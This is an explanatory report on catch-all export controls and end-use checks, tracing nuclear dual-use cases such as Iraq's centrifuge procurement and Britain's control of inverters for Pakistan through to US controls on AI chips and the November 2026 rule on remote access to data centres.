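# Catch-all export controls and end-use checks, from nuclear dual-use goods to AI chips

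## Background: dual-use goods, control lists and the steps of an export check

Export controls are government rules on what may leave a country's territory, and which countries and buyers may receive it. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which are goods, materials, software or technology with both civil and military or weapons-related uses. For example, a machine that forms steel tubes for industry can also form tubes for a uranium centrifuge.

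The category of dual-use goods goes back at least to the seventeenth century, when, as Evans (2014) recounts in *Revising export control lists*, the jurist Hugo Grotius divided goods into those useful only in war, those useless in war and those useful in both war and peace. He thought a belligerent's right to stop goods of the third kind depended on the state of the war. Modern controls also apply in peacetime, and most of the trade they cover is legitimate, so a government cannot stop all of it. Officials must pick out the few harmful sales, usually with little more than a technical description and the buyer's account of itself.

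### How a control list works

A control list is a government's published list of items that need an export licence. Its entries define items by technical properties and thresholds, and rarely by product name. Evans gives the example of infrared cameras. He did not find that term in the European Union's dual-use list, which instead had an entry for imaging cameras with a particular kind of two-dimensional heat-sensing array, whose elements respond to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres. A camera maker has to compare its data sheet with that wording. American nuclear export rules also use technical thresholds. The *Code of Federal Regulations* lists maraging steel, a very strong alloy, among the materials for a centrifuge's rotating parts if its tensile strength (the pulling stress it can bear before breaking) is 1.95 gigapascals or more.

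National control lists tend to share a layout. The UK government's *UK Consolidated Strategic Export Control Lists* (2025), for example, run from nuclear materials in category 0 to aerospace in category 9, with electronics in category 3 and computers in category 4.

Once an item meets a threshold, a government may let it go freely to an ally but require a licence for other destinations. In the European Union, no listed item may leave the customs territory without an authorisation, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a body that works on treaty verification. If the exporter needs a licence, a licensing officer judges whether the product matches an entry and whether the sale should go ahead. In Evans's view, most applications probably succeed, and the system exists to stop the minority that should not.

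Experts disagree about how precise the entries should be. A precise list lets a company see for itself whether it needs a licence, and leaves goods that raise no concern uncontrolled. But officials must keep rewriting it as the technology changes, and a very exact entry can come close to a public blueprint. Evans also notes that precision gives companies more room to argue that their product is not on the list. A broad list needs less frequent updating but produces many more licence applications. Any numerical threshold leaves some goods just below it. To cover them, many governments add a catch-all clause, which requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. The end user is whoever will finally hold or use the item, and the end use is what they will do with it.

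Three more terms describe what can happen to goods after they leave the exporting country. Re-export means sending an imported item on to another country. The United States applies its own licensing rules to many re-exports, so a Malaysian firm may need an American licence to sell a server on to China. Transshipment means moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination, as happens with much ordinary freight. Diversion means passing an exported item to a user, use or country that the exporting government did not authorise.

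A buyer can put a machine to a different use without moving it. The German company H+H Metalform delivered a tube-forming machine to a Brazilian naval organisation in early 1984 for making rocket parts. When H+H's co-owner Dietrich Hinze visited in 1987, the machine was still in the building to which the company had sent it, but the staff were trying to make centrifuge parts on it, according to exportcontrols.info's case study *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*. Hinze told them that this was a different project from the one for which he had supplied the machine.

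### Iraq and the dual-use guidelines of 1992

Nuclear export controls began with equipment that has no real civil use outside the nuclear industry. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids its members to supply non-nuclear-weapon states with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing or producing nuclear material for bombs or reactors, unless the material comes under international safeguards. These safeguards are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty did not define the equipment, but a committee of supplier states did in 1974, in what became the "trigger list". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the committee's explanation that the list has this name because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards.

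India exploded a nuclear device the same year. In response, the main suppliers, including France, which was then outside the treaty, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which agrees common guidelines and lists for nuclear and nuclear-related exports. Its first guidelines came out in 1978 with their own trigger list. The group then stopped meeting for more than thirteen years. In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Strulak (1993) attributes this to commercial interest rather than the Cold War, since some suppliers did not want stricter conditions on their sales. He was well placed to judge, having chaired the group's 1992 meeting, but he offers this as his opinion.

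Iraq exposed the gap by running a secret weapons programme while it belonged to the treaty. According to the group's own history, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Australia* (1997), a large part of Iraq's effort went into buying dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build its own trigger-list items.

Centrifuges were one of several routes to bomb material that Iraq tried, and they show how this works. A centrifuge is a tube, the rotor, that spins uranium gas about 1,000 times a second, as the Washington Institute describes it. The spinning partly separates the lighter uranium that a bomb needs from the heavier kind, and the gas passes on to the next machine, through a chain of a thousand or more that engineers call a cascade. The rotor has to be thin, even and extremely strong. Two dual-use goods bear directly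 on it:

- **A flow-forming machine** makes thin-walled, precise metal tubes that withstand pressure. Missile and rocket makers use it for casings, and a centrifuge programme uses it for rotors.
- **Maraging steel** is strong and fairly light for its strength, so a rotor made from it can spin faster and separate more uranium. It can serve in the bomb itself as well, according to a press account that the Wisconsin Project republished as *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*.

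Iraq ordered both. H+H signed a contract worth 6.3 million Deutsche Marks in December 1988 for a flow-forming machine and related equipment, and the goods went to Iraq by truck through Turkey at the end of 1989. They were for a planned centrifuge factory at Al Furat. exportcontrols.info's *Table List of Key Contracts or Orders* also lists orders for computer-controlled machine tools, maraging steel, a welding machine, furnaces and balancing machines for the factory. None of these items was a centrifuge, but together they made up most of a workshop for making centrifuges. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* estimates that 1,500 centrifuges of Iraq's early design could have produced about 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for one weapon.

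The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons programmes after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraqi engineers had failed to make a working rotor from maraging steel. According to the group's *Nuclear*, they had built two centrifuges by mid-1990, both with carbon-fibre rotors from abroad. Money and machines did not make up for missing skill, and exportcontrols.info considers H+H's introductions to German centrifuge experts more important than any equipment it sold. Even afterwards, it was hard to establish what the equipment had been bought for. United Nations inspectors recorded eight H+H flow-forming machines at one Iraqi plant in February 1993, and Iraqi officials maintained that these had made parts for 122-millimetre rockets. The machines' design is consistent with making either rocket parts or centrifuge rotors.

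The suppliers had begun to see the problem before the Gulf War. According to Strulak, they already knew that buyers exploited differences between national rules, hid the true end use, shipped through third countries or bought in secret. The war showed the extent of these evasions. The group met again in The Hague in March 1991 and negotiated for a year. In Warsaw on 3 April 1992, its 27 members adopted guidelines for dual-use exports and a list of "some 65 items" (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1992). The arrangement took effect on 1 January 1993.

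Items on this list can still be exported. Under the basic principle, a supplier should not transfer a listed item if it is for use in nuclear explosives or unsafeguarded nuclear work, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to such uses, or if the transfer would be contrary to the aim of preventing proliferation. All three tests concern the buyer and its plans, so a licensing officer who has confirmed that an item is on the list must still find out who wants it and why.

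The members also agreed to tell one another about refusals, and to consult any member that had refused a sale before approving it themselves. This makes it harder for a buyer to try one member country after another until a government approves the sale. Each government still makes its own licensing decisions under its own law.

### AI chips and US controls since 2022

An AI chip is a processor that can perform thousands of calculations at the same time, as training and running AI models requires. An AI server is a computer that holds several such chips, commonly eight, along with ordinary processors, memory, networking and cooling. Large buyers usually take delivery of servers. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips, but a different company often assembles and sells the server. The US control list has entries for both chips and servers, with chips under electronics and servers under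 computers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices dual-use exports, measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is above BIS's threshold of 4,800.

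The controls date from August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best chips to China. A general rule followed in October 2022. It applied to chips that reached the performance threshold and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, essentially an A100 with a slower connection, which needed no licence. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay below the new limits. The government imposed a licence requirement on that too in April 2025, then began granting licences in the summer. Evans had said that a precise list needs this kind of repeated revision, but here the manufacturer was also designing its products to the threshold. The NSG's trigger list,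 by comparison, did not change during the 1980s.

US policy on who could buy advanced chips also changed. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export them almost anywhere in the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved customers in China, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review. The H200 stayed on the control list, with a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

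American chipmakers have since won approval to sell Chinese buyers a combined total of about 880,000 H200 chips and comparable AMD MI325X chips, according to congressional records reported in The Korea Times article *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. These approvals don't show that any chips have arrived. Some members of Congress want tighter rules, partly because the Pentagon has linked some of the approved buyers to the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that restrictions shelter Chinese chipmakers from competition and push them to innovate. Whichever side is right, there is still a need to know who ends up with the chips. This was the situation until mid-November 2026, when the administration issued new rules on remote access to chips in foreign data centres.

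### The steps of a check

The exporter must first decide whether a sale needs a licence. It compares the product with the control list, looks at the destination and, for an unlisted item, considers what it knows about the end use. The licensing office, which in the United States is BIS, sees only the sales for which someone applies. Evans points out that the procedure assumes companies will apply rather than just ship.

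The next step is to test the buyer's declaration, usually an end-user certificate. This is a statement signed by the buyer or its government that names the end user and end use and limits resale. The exporter collects the certificate, and the licensing office judges whether to believe it. Both also screen the buyer against lists of restricted parties, including the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. They also look for signs of a front company, a firm that buys in its own name to hide the real end user. A fact that obliges the seller to inquire further before shipping is called a red flag.

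At the border, customs officers compare the goods with the licence. They may be the last officials of the exporting country to see the goods before the buyer receives them.

Government inspectors do most of the checking after delivery. An end-use check is a government's inquiry into a foreign party to a transaction, before or after shipment. A post-shipment verification is a check after delivery, usually a visit to the site to see the item. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear facilities under safeguards but do not routinely check machine tools in ordinary factories, so that task falls to the exporting government. Sellers sometimes carry out their own checks, and Nvidia says that it does so at its customers' sites. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia has also said it will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool. This is a form of location verification, a technical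 test of where a chip is or cannot be, which might make an inspector's visit unnecessary or help inspectors decide which sites to visit.

When a check fails, the licensing office can refuse the buyer's next application or restrict the buyer by name, the seller can stop supplying, and prosecutors can bring charges, though the charges may not match the harm. In 1994, a German court convicted senior H+H officials of export violations involving conventional arms and ballistic missiles. In 1995 and 1996, prosecutors learned the details of the company's help to the centrifuge programme, but they filed no further charges.

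## Deciding whether an unlisted item needs a licence: catch-all clauses in nuclear trade

A seller using a control list checks whether the product meets a threshold. A catch-all clause can require a licence even for an ordinary product, depending on how it will be used. Governments adopted these clauses only gradually, and British officials had none to apply in a 1970s case that called for one.

### Britain and Pakistan's inverters

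An inverter changes the frequency of an electricity supply, which controls how fast a motor turns. Lifts and many other electrically driven machines use inverters. A centrifuge needs one with a particularly high operating frequency because its rotor spins so fast. Nuclear suppliers had no common control on either kind.

Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, reconstructs what happened next from British government files. By 1976 officials knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters for uranium enrichment, and inferred that it was pursuing the centrifuge route. Britain could stop its own sales, persuade other countries to stop theirs, or seek a general agreement on dual-use goods. The natural place for such an agreement was the NSG, but by 1978 it had stopped meeting.

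In October 1978 the government decided to bring inverters under export control. The Department of Trade agreed somewhat reluctantly. One of its officials doubted that the control would work and worried about its effect on non-nuclear trade, but he saw no other practicable way to prevent the sale. He assumed that the government would withhold licences only if the inverters "could be used and are likely to be used with gas centrifuges". This was an end-use test, but officials could apply it only after adding inverters to the control list, so suppliers of harmless inverters had to apply for licences too. A catch-all clause would have let officials apply the same test to just the sale that worried them.

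British diplomats then asked other countries to follow. They approached five that they believed made suitable inverters (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland) and six more that they thought might be able to make them. They did not approach others, including the Soviet Union, China, India and Brazil. They went country by country partly because France preferred informal contacts and partly because they feared that the Soviet Union would exploit the matter politically. In 1981 Britain also proposed controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee, the group that had drawn up the first trigger list. That committee's mandate covered only equipment specially designed for nuclear use, so it could do little about dual-use goods.

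Some countries agreed to control dual-use items during the 1980s, but Stewart describes the process as slow and ad hoc. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, the year Britain imposed its control and two years after the first warning. Stewart thinks the NSG would probably have coordinated controls on dual-use goods if it had kept meeting. That seems likely, but a group relying only on a list would still have had to add each item after somebody noticed a purchase.

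A British official said in January 1979 that British trade would be seriously damaged if the government treated every export of such goods as sensitive, but that some of the goods might go to a weapons programme if it accepted every end use that sounded reasonable.

### How the clause spread

The United States had a catch-all clause for nuclear end uses before most other suppliers. In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, after the government learned that Iraq had strengthened its weapons programmes with imports that needed no licence. The initiative mainly extended catch-all controls, though it is sometimes taken as their start. The nuclear clause was already in effect, according to *The Office of Nuclear and Missile Technology Controls*, a chapter in the 1998 annual report of the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), as BIS was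 called until 2002. The initiative added similar clauses for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. It also restricted what American citizens and companies could do to support such projects, even if they exported nothing themselves.

The European Union and Australia adopted catch-all controls in 1995, Japan in 1996 and Argentina in 1997. The 1998 report estimated that about two-thirds of the members of the NSG and of its missile counterpart, the Missile Technology Control Regime, had some form of catch-all clause. A year later BXA put the share at "virtually all". New laws alone probably don't explain so large a change in one year. The NSG had surveyed its members' catch-all controls in 1998, so BXA may have had better information.

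The EU has rewritten its dual-use law three times since 1995 and has kept the catch-all clause. It is Article 4 of both *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) and the current *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The United Kingdom kept the 2009 text when it left the EU system, but gave the power to notify exporters to the Secretary of State.

The NSG adopted a catch-all provision in 2004, at its meeting in Göteborg. Most members already had one by then, so the change mainly set a common minimum and gave the remaining governments a reason to legislate. The guidelines are not legally binding, however.

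In April of the same year, soon after the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's supply network, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires all states, including the many outside the NSG, to set up domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to the NSG's account of the resolution, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, these must include end-user controls. But the resolution does not prescribe a catch-all clause, and its definition of "related materials" refers to goods that treaties, supplier arrangements or national lists already cover. A government could therefore argue that it had complied by checking only the end users of listed goods.

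### Which end uses count

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) ask each member to require a licence for unlisted items if some or all of them "are or may be intended" for use in a "nuclear explosive activity". A possible intention is enough, even if it concerns only part of the order. If a buyer wants a hundred gauges and plans to send ten to a weapons laboratory, the whole order needs a licence.

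The catch-all provision is surprisingly narrow in the activities it covers. The rule for listed goods covers both nuclear explosive activity and "unsafeguarded nuclear fuel-cycle activity", but the catch-all covers only the first. The guidelines define a nuclear explosive activity as work on a nuclear explosive device or its parts, from research through to maintenance. The second term refers to work on plants such as reactors and enrichment facilities that are under no obligation to accept IAEA inspection. If the provision had existed in 1978, it would have covered inverters for Pakistan's enrichment plant only if officials could connect the plant to a bomb.

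National laws can go further. The American clause covers nuclear explosives and unsafeguarded nuclear work. It also covers some safeguarded work, such as enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, because the same plant can make material for a reactor or a bomb. The EU's clause lists many activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including production, storage and maintenance. It also applies to missiles that can deliver these weapons and to certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

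### Knowledge, suspicion and notice

Exporters usually can't check how a customer uses their goods, so a catch-all clause has to specify how much they must know before they need a licence. Three conditions appear in national laws: the authority has told the exporter that the goods may be for a weapons programme, the exporter knows this, or the exporter has grounds to suspect it.

The informed notice is the easiest condition to apply. The government writes to the exporter, who must then obtain a licence whatever it believes about the buyer. American, European and Japanese rules all contain this power, and the US government used it for AI chips in its August 2022 letter to Nvidia. Under this condition, the government has to find the suspect sale. The EU has recently relied on notices in another part of its law, which covers goods on one member state's national list but not on the EU list. The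 law firm Bird & Bird points out in *New EU export controls* that exporters have no duty of due diligence under that provision, since they need a licence only if an authority has told them so.

An American exporter that knows its goods are for a prohibited nuclear use must have a licence, whereas a European exporter that is "aware" of such a use must notify its national authority, which decides whether to require one. The European exporter therefore doesn't have to decide for itself whether a licence is needed, but it must report facts that may lose it the sale.

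American regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, which reduces a seller's incentive to avoid asking questions. The government may infer that awareness from a seller's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. A sales manager who tells staff not to ask where a pump is going may therefore be in the same legal position as one who knows. The EU regulation does not define awareness in this way and leaves penalties to the member states, so the consequences of avoiding the facts depend more on national law.

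The EU also lets each member state add a suspicion rule. The Belgian version, which applies in Flanders and Wallonia, requires a licence when an exporter "has grounds for suspecting" that unlisted goods may be for one of the prohibited uses. This is a much heavier duty, because the exporter has to weigh incomplete evidence about a foreign customer and may break the law by judging it wrongly.

Member states disagree about whether to impose it. Seven of the 27 had adopted the rule by February 2022, and Belgium had done so in part (Official Journal of the European Union, *Information Note*, 2022). By May 2026 at least twelve had it (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden had added it, while the Netherlands had dropped it. Germany, France, Spain and Poland still did not have it. Their authorities can still send notices, and exporters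 there must still report what they know, so the lack of this rule does not make their controls weak.

Japan's rules depend less on what the exporter believes than on the information it has. A Japanese exporter needs a licence if the contract, other documents or the buyer's statements indicate a weapons use. The economy ministry also publishes a Foreign End User List of organisations that it links to such weapons. An exporter selling to a listed buyer needs a licence unless the circumstances make clear that the goods are for something else. It therefore has to be able to show a harmless use, whereas an American exporter in a doubtful case has to judge whether a weapons use is highly probable.

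### An order for a pressure gauge

Suppose a control list covers a type of pressure gauge when it is accurate to better than 1 per cent. A manufacturer makes a cheaper model that is accurate to 1.5 per cent. A trading firm the manufacturer has never heard of orders forty and describes their purpose as "industrial use".

The manufacturer first checks the list. The gauge itself does not meet the threshold, but it may still be controlled because of a component inside it. Under the NSG's general notes, an exporter should not be able to defeat the controls by putting a listed component inside an unlisted product. Governments should therefore treat the product as controlled if the component is its principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. This will not normally apply to an ordinary gauge. The manufacturer then checks the destination and whether the firm is on any list of restricted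 parties. If neither check finds a restriction, only the catch-all clause can create a licence requirement.

A trading firm is normally not the end user, so the obvious step is to ask who is. If, for example, the firm names a dairy that is replacing the gauges on its drying equipment, and the dairy confirms the order, then the sale is an ordinary one and the manufacturer doesn't need a licence under any of the rules above.

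Suppose instead that the firm will not name its customer, and that its technical questions concern a highly corrosive gas that no dairy would use. The manufacturer does not know where the gauges are going, but it has grounds for suspicion. In Italy it needs a licence. In Germany suspicion alone does not create the requirement, although the manufacturer can ask the authorities for advice. In the United States the answer depends on whether the signs indicate a high probability of a prohibited use. The manufacturer can't improve its position by ending the conversation, since that might itself be evidence of wilful avoidance.

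In a third version, the firm accidentally forwards an email showing that the gauges are for an enrichment plant in a weapons programme. The American manufacturer must apply for a licence, and the European one must notify its authority and wait for a decision. In the last version, the manufacturer believes the story about the dairy but receives a government notice before the gauges leave. It then needs a licence, even if it acted in good faith.

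| What the manufacturer has | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credible civil end use | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Grounds for suspicion | Licence if a prohibited use is highly probable | No licence on this ground alone | Licence |
| Knowledge of a weapons use | Licence | Notify the authority, which decides | Licence; the authority must also hear of it |
| A notice from the authority | Licence | Licence | Licence |

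A licence requirement lets an official examine the sale before deciding whether to allow it. The official might ask questions based on the NSG's guidelines for listed goods, such as whether the gauge is appropriate for the stated use and whether that use is appropriate for this buyer. Other questions are whether the buyer has taken part in secret procurement, diverted earlier purchases or been refused elsewhere. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* (Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, 2007) observes that a licensing officer can easily look up whether a country belongs to a treaty, but these questions are harder to answer. They require technical evaluation and records on individual buyers, some of which only other governments hold.

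### Sharing refusals between suppliers

If the official refuses, the trading firm can try a manufacturer in another country. The NSG's 1992 agreement to share refusals and consult on them, often called the "no undercut" rule, is meant to prevent this. Its terms, which Anthony and colleagues quote, require members to consult on any "essentially identical" transfer. After consulting, a government may still approve the sale, but it must tell the other members, and the original restriction no longer applies to them.

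The arrangement therefore gives no government a veto. Members exchange notices of refusal at regular meetings and through a secure database developed by Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

The 1992 rule works less well for catch-all refusals because it covers only equipment, material and technology in the NSG's annex, which by definition excludes an unlisted gauge. Under the current guidelines, suppliers are only "encouraged to share information" on catch-all denials. BXA reported in 1999 that it had actively shared such information, but other members were not obliged to consult BXA before allowing a similar sale.

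Refusals of unlisted items are also harder for other members to act on. When a government refuses a listed item, officials elsewhere can recognise a similar application because every member has the same entry in its own rules. No common entry describes a gauge with 1.5 per cent accuracy, and a rival manufacturer's model may be somewhat different. The second government may not even receive an application, because its exporter has no reason to think the sale needs a licence. To stop the sale, officials would have to identify the exporter and send it a notice.

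They would also have to know why the first government objected. When an item is unlisted, the objection generally concerns the buyer, and the evidence may come from an intelligence source that the government does not want to reveal. Anthony and colleagues note that governments differ in how willing they are to exchange information about particular end users, and that privacy laws limit what they can collect and share. A warning that says only that a firm is suspect is easier to send, but it gives the recipient less evidence to defend its decision if the exporter challenges it.

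### Uncertainty, cost and intelligence

Exporters' most basic complaint is that they can't tell in advance whether a catch-all clause applies to them. A manufacturer can check a gauge's specifications against the thresholds in a control list, but there is no measurable threshold for "grounds for suspecting". Governments have tried to reduce the uncertainty by publishing what they know about buyers. BXA began its Entity List in 1997 for this purpose, and sent staff to industry briefings and seminars. These measures help with buyers the government has already identified, but do little for a seller facing an unknown trading firm, since a buyer who isn't on the list may still be unsafe.

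The burden probably falls hardest on small firms. A large exporter can employ people to investigate customers and spread the cost over many sales, while a firm that sells a few gauges abroad each year may have nobody who can judge whether they could be put to nuclear use. Relying on informed notices would spare such a firm this work, but the government would have to find out about the sale on its own, perhaps within the few days before the goods leave.

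These drawbacks have to be weighed against those of the alternative, a longer control list. Until January 1998 the United States required licences for pipes, valves and cranes associated with turbines and generators in nuclear power stations. Breweries used the same kinds of fittings because they resist corrosion. According to *The Office of Nuclear and Missile Technology Controls*, BXA then removed the licence requirement from 80 to 90 per cent of the items used in commercial nuclear power plants, for civil exports to most countries. Because the catch-all clause still applied, an exporter who knew that a valve was for a weapons programme still needed a licence. Having such a clause lets a government shorten its list in this way, which is a good answer to the British official's worry about non-nuclear trade, at least for sellers whose customers are easy to identify.

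Uneven rules are harder to defend because the EU is a single market in which most controlled goods move freely between member states, so a buyer may be able to order through whichever country has the loosest rules. Anthony and colleagues argue that all member states need to apply the same criteria when they assess licence applications, or they will compromise the whole system. The argument seems at least as strong for the rules on whether an exporter has to apply at all. The suspicion rule has spread from seven countries to at least twelve, which reduces the gap but also means that more exporters have the heavier duty while competitors in Germany and France do not.

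The clause depends on intelligence whichever condition a government chooses. Officials can send a notice only if they learn of a sale in time, and even a careful exporter may see nothing wrong with a well-prepared order. In 1976, by contrast, British officials knew about Pakistan's interest in inverters but did not yet have a suitable control. A catch-all clause would have removed the legal delay, but it would not have helped with purchases that nobody had noticed.

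It is difficult to say how often the clause stops a sale. BXA's 1999 account of its catch-all denials gives no number, and NSG members discuss proliferation cases in confidence. Even a full count of refusals would be hard to interpret, because it would leave out orders that sellers turned down themselves after asking a few questions and buyers who gave up when questioned.

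## Applying end-use clauses to AI chips and data centres

Advanced AI chips are on the control list, unlike the pressure gauge accurate to 1.5 per cent, but whether they need an American licence also depends on the destination and buyer. Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country wherever those companies operated, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). A Malaysian or Brazilian company with no parent in an arms-embargoed country could buy them without a licence. An end-use clause can require a licence for such sales, as it can for the gauge.

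A company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet, whereas a gauge has to be where its user's equipment is. End-use clauses for chips have therefore come to cover who uses the computing power as well as who holds the chip.

### Training a model as an end use

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule, and published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. The statement explained how existing end-use clauses on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence apply to training, without creating a new control. An exporter may need a licence to sell chips to a cloud company in an otherwise unrestricted country if the exporter knows that the company will use them to train a model for a Chinese party and that the model will serve a weapons programme or military intelligence. A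 cloud company that already owns the chips may need a licence to start such work, and so may Americans who help with it.

This test is hard for a seller to apply. A gauge maker can ask whether a dairy has any use for a gauge that resists a corrosive gas. A chip seller has a harder task because a model that summarises documents can summarise invoices or intercepted messages, and its developer may not have decided which when the chips are sold. Other BIS guidance that month directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). An exporter can check a site's size more easily than a model's purpose, but size reveals little about who the customers are.

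### Malaysia's permit for American chips

Malaysia acted two months later, under pressure from Washington. Its list of strategic items did not include AI chips, so the trade ministry used the catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Since July 2025, anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, has needed a permit. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand.

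The permit lets Malaysian officials examine re-exports that American customs officers never see. But Malaysia does not require a licence to import the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, so officials have no record of arrivals to compare with departures. In December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he asked Washington for a list of importers.

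The permit rule also does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia. In November Johari discussed the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company accused of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he could not see what law an investigation would use if such a firm bought chips for its own data centres. The industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

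### Why renting escapes a control on shipments

A Chinese company that rents computing power sends its data and code to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, trains a model on the chips there, and downloads the result. The exporter shipped the chips to an eligible buyer, who still has them, so customs officers have nothing to stop and a post-shipment verification would find every chip in the right place.

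BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". In October 2023 BIS required a licence for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not expressly cover renting. It therefore seemed that Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the ranking of AI chip importers over the same period. Import figures alone don't show how many of the chips were rented out and how many were diverted to China, but National Law Review attributes the rise largely to renting, while accepting that some were probably diverted.

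BIS began to deal with remote users in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on chip sales to China. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the Chinese importer must screen its own customers so that no prohibited party gains remote access. The result was rather odd, because chips licensed for China came with a duty to screen remote users, while chips sold freely to Malaysia had no equivalent condition.

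The position was still unclear in spring 2026. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in May that the 2025 announcement on the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, so it could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. BIS then confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies still needed licences anywhere in the world, because that requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS did not tell legitimate data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

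### The data-centre control of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", an interim final rule, which means it binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. It took effect on 19 November, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

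Its main addition to the regulations is section 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that they are destined for a foreign data centre that provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to certain companies, called "covered companies" here. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' total processing performance. A covered company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran.

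The control applies to chips going anywhere outside the United States. Chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so National Law Review concludes that the rule as written does not stop a Chinese company from renting them.

The knowledge test is stricter than the one for an ordinary unlisted item. "Knowledge" still includes awareness of a high probability, but the supplier is also expected to obtain details of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. A refusal is enough by itself to create a licence requirement, whereas with the gauge, a trading firm's refusal to name its customer was one sign for an American manufacturer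 to weigh.

A data centre may fall under the control because of a customer that has no Chinese owner. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cites the rule's preamble, which treats computing power as "for" a Chinese company if a customer from elsewhere uses it to train models for that company or provides the company with models. The supplier therefore has to ask the data centre about its customers, and the data centre has to ask those customers whom they work for.

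The control also continues after delivery. The Brazilian naval organisation in the 1980s put its tube-forming machine to a new use without moving it, and a data centre can similarly change how its chips are used by signing a new customer. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country. The owner or operator needs authorisation for that change, even if it had no part in importing the chips. When suppliers ship without a licence, they must warn the recipient of this duty (National Law Review, 2026).

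BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and its usual licence exceptions don't apply. Suppliers are exempt if they file a report and the computing power is used only for a "commercial recommender system", the kind online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content to users. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content. Since the same chips can often run both kinds of system, the exemption relies heavily on the operator's account of how it uses them.

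### How many chips reach the threshold

Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre exceeds the threshold of 12,000,000 when it provides covered companies with 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so about 223 chips, or 28 servers, are enough. The threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, so unless BIS raises it, fewer chips will be enough to exceed it with each generation.

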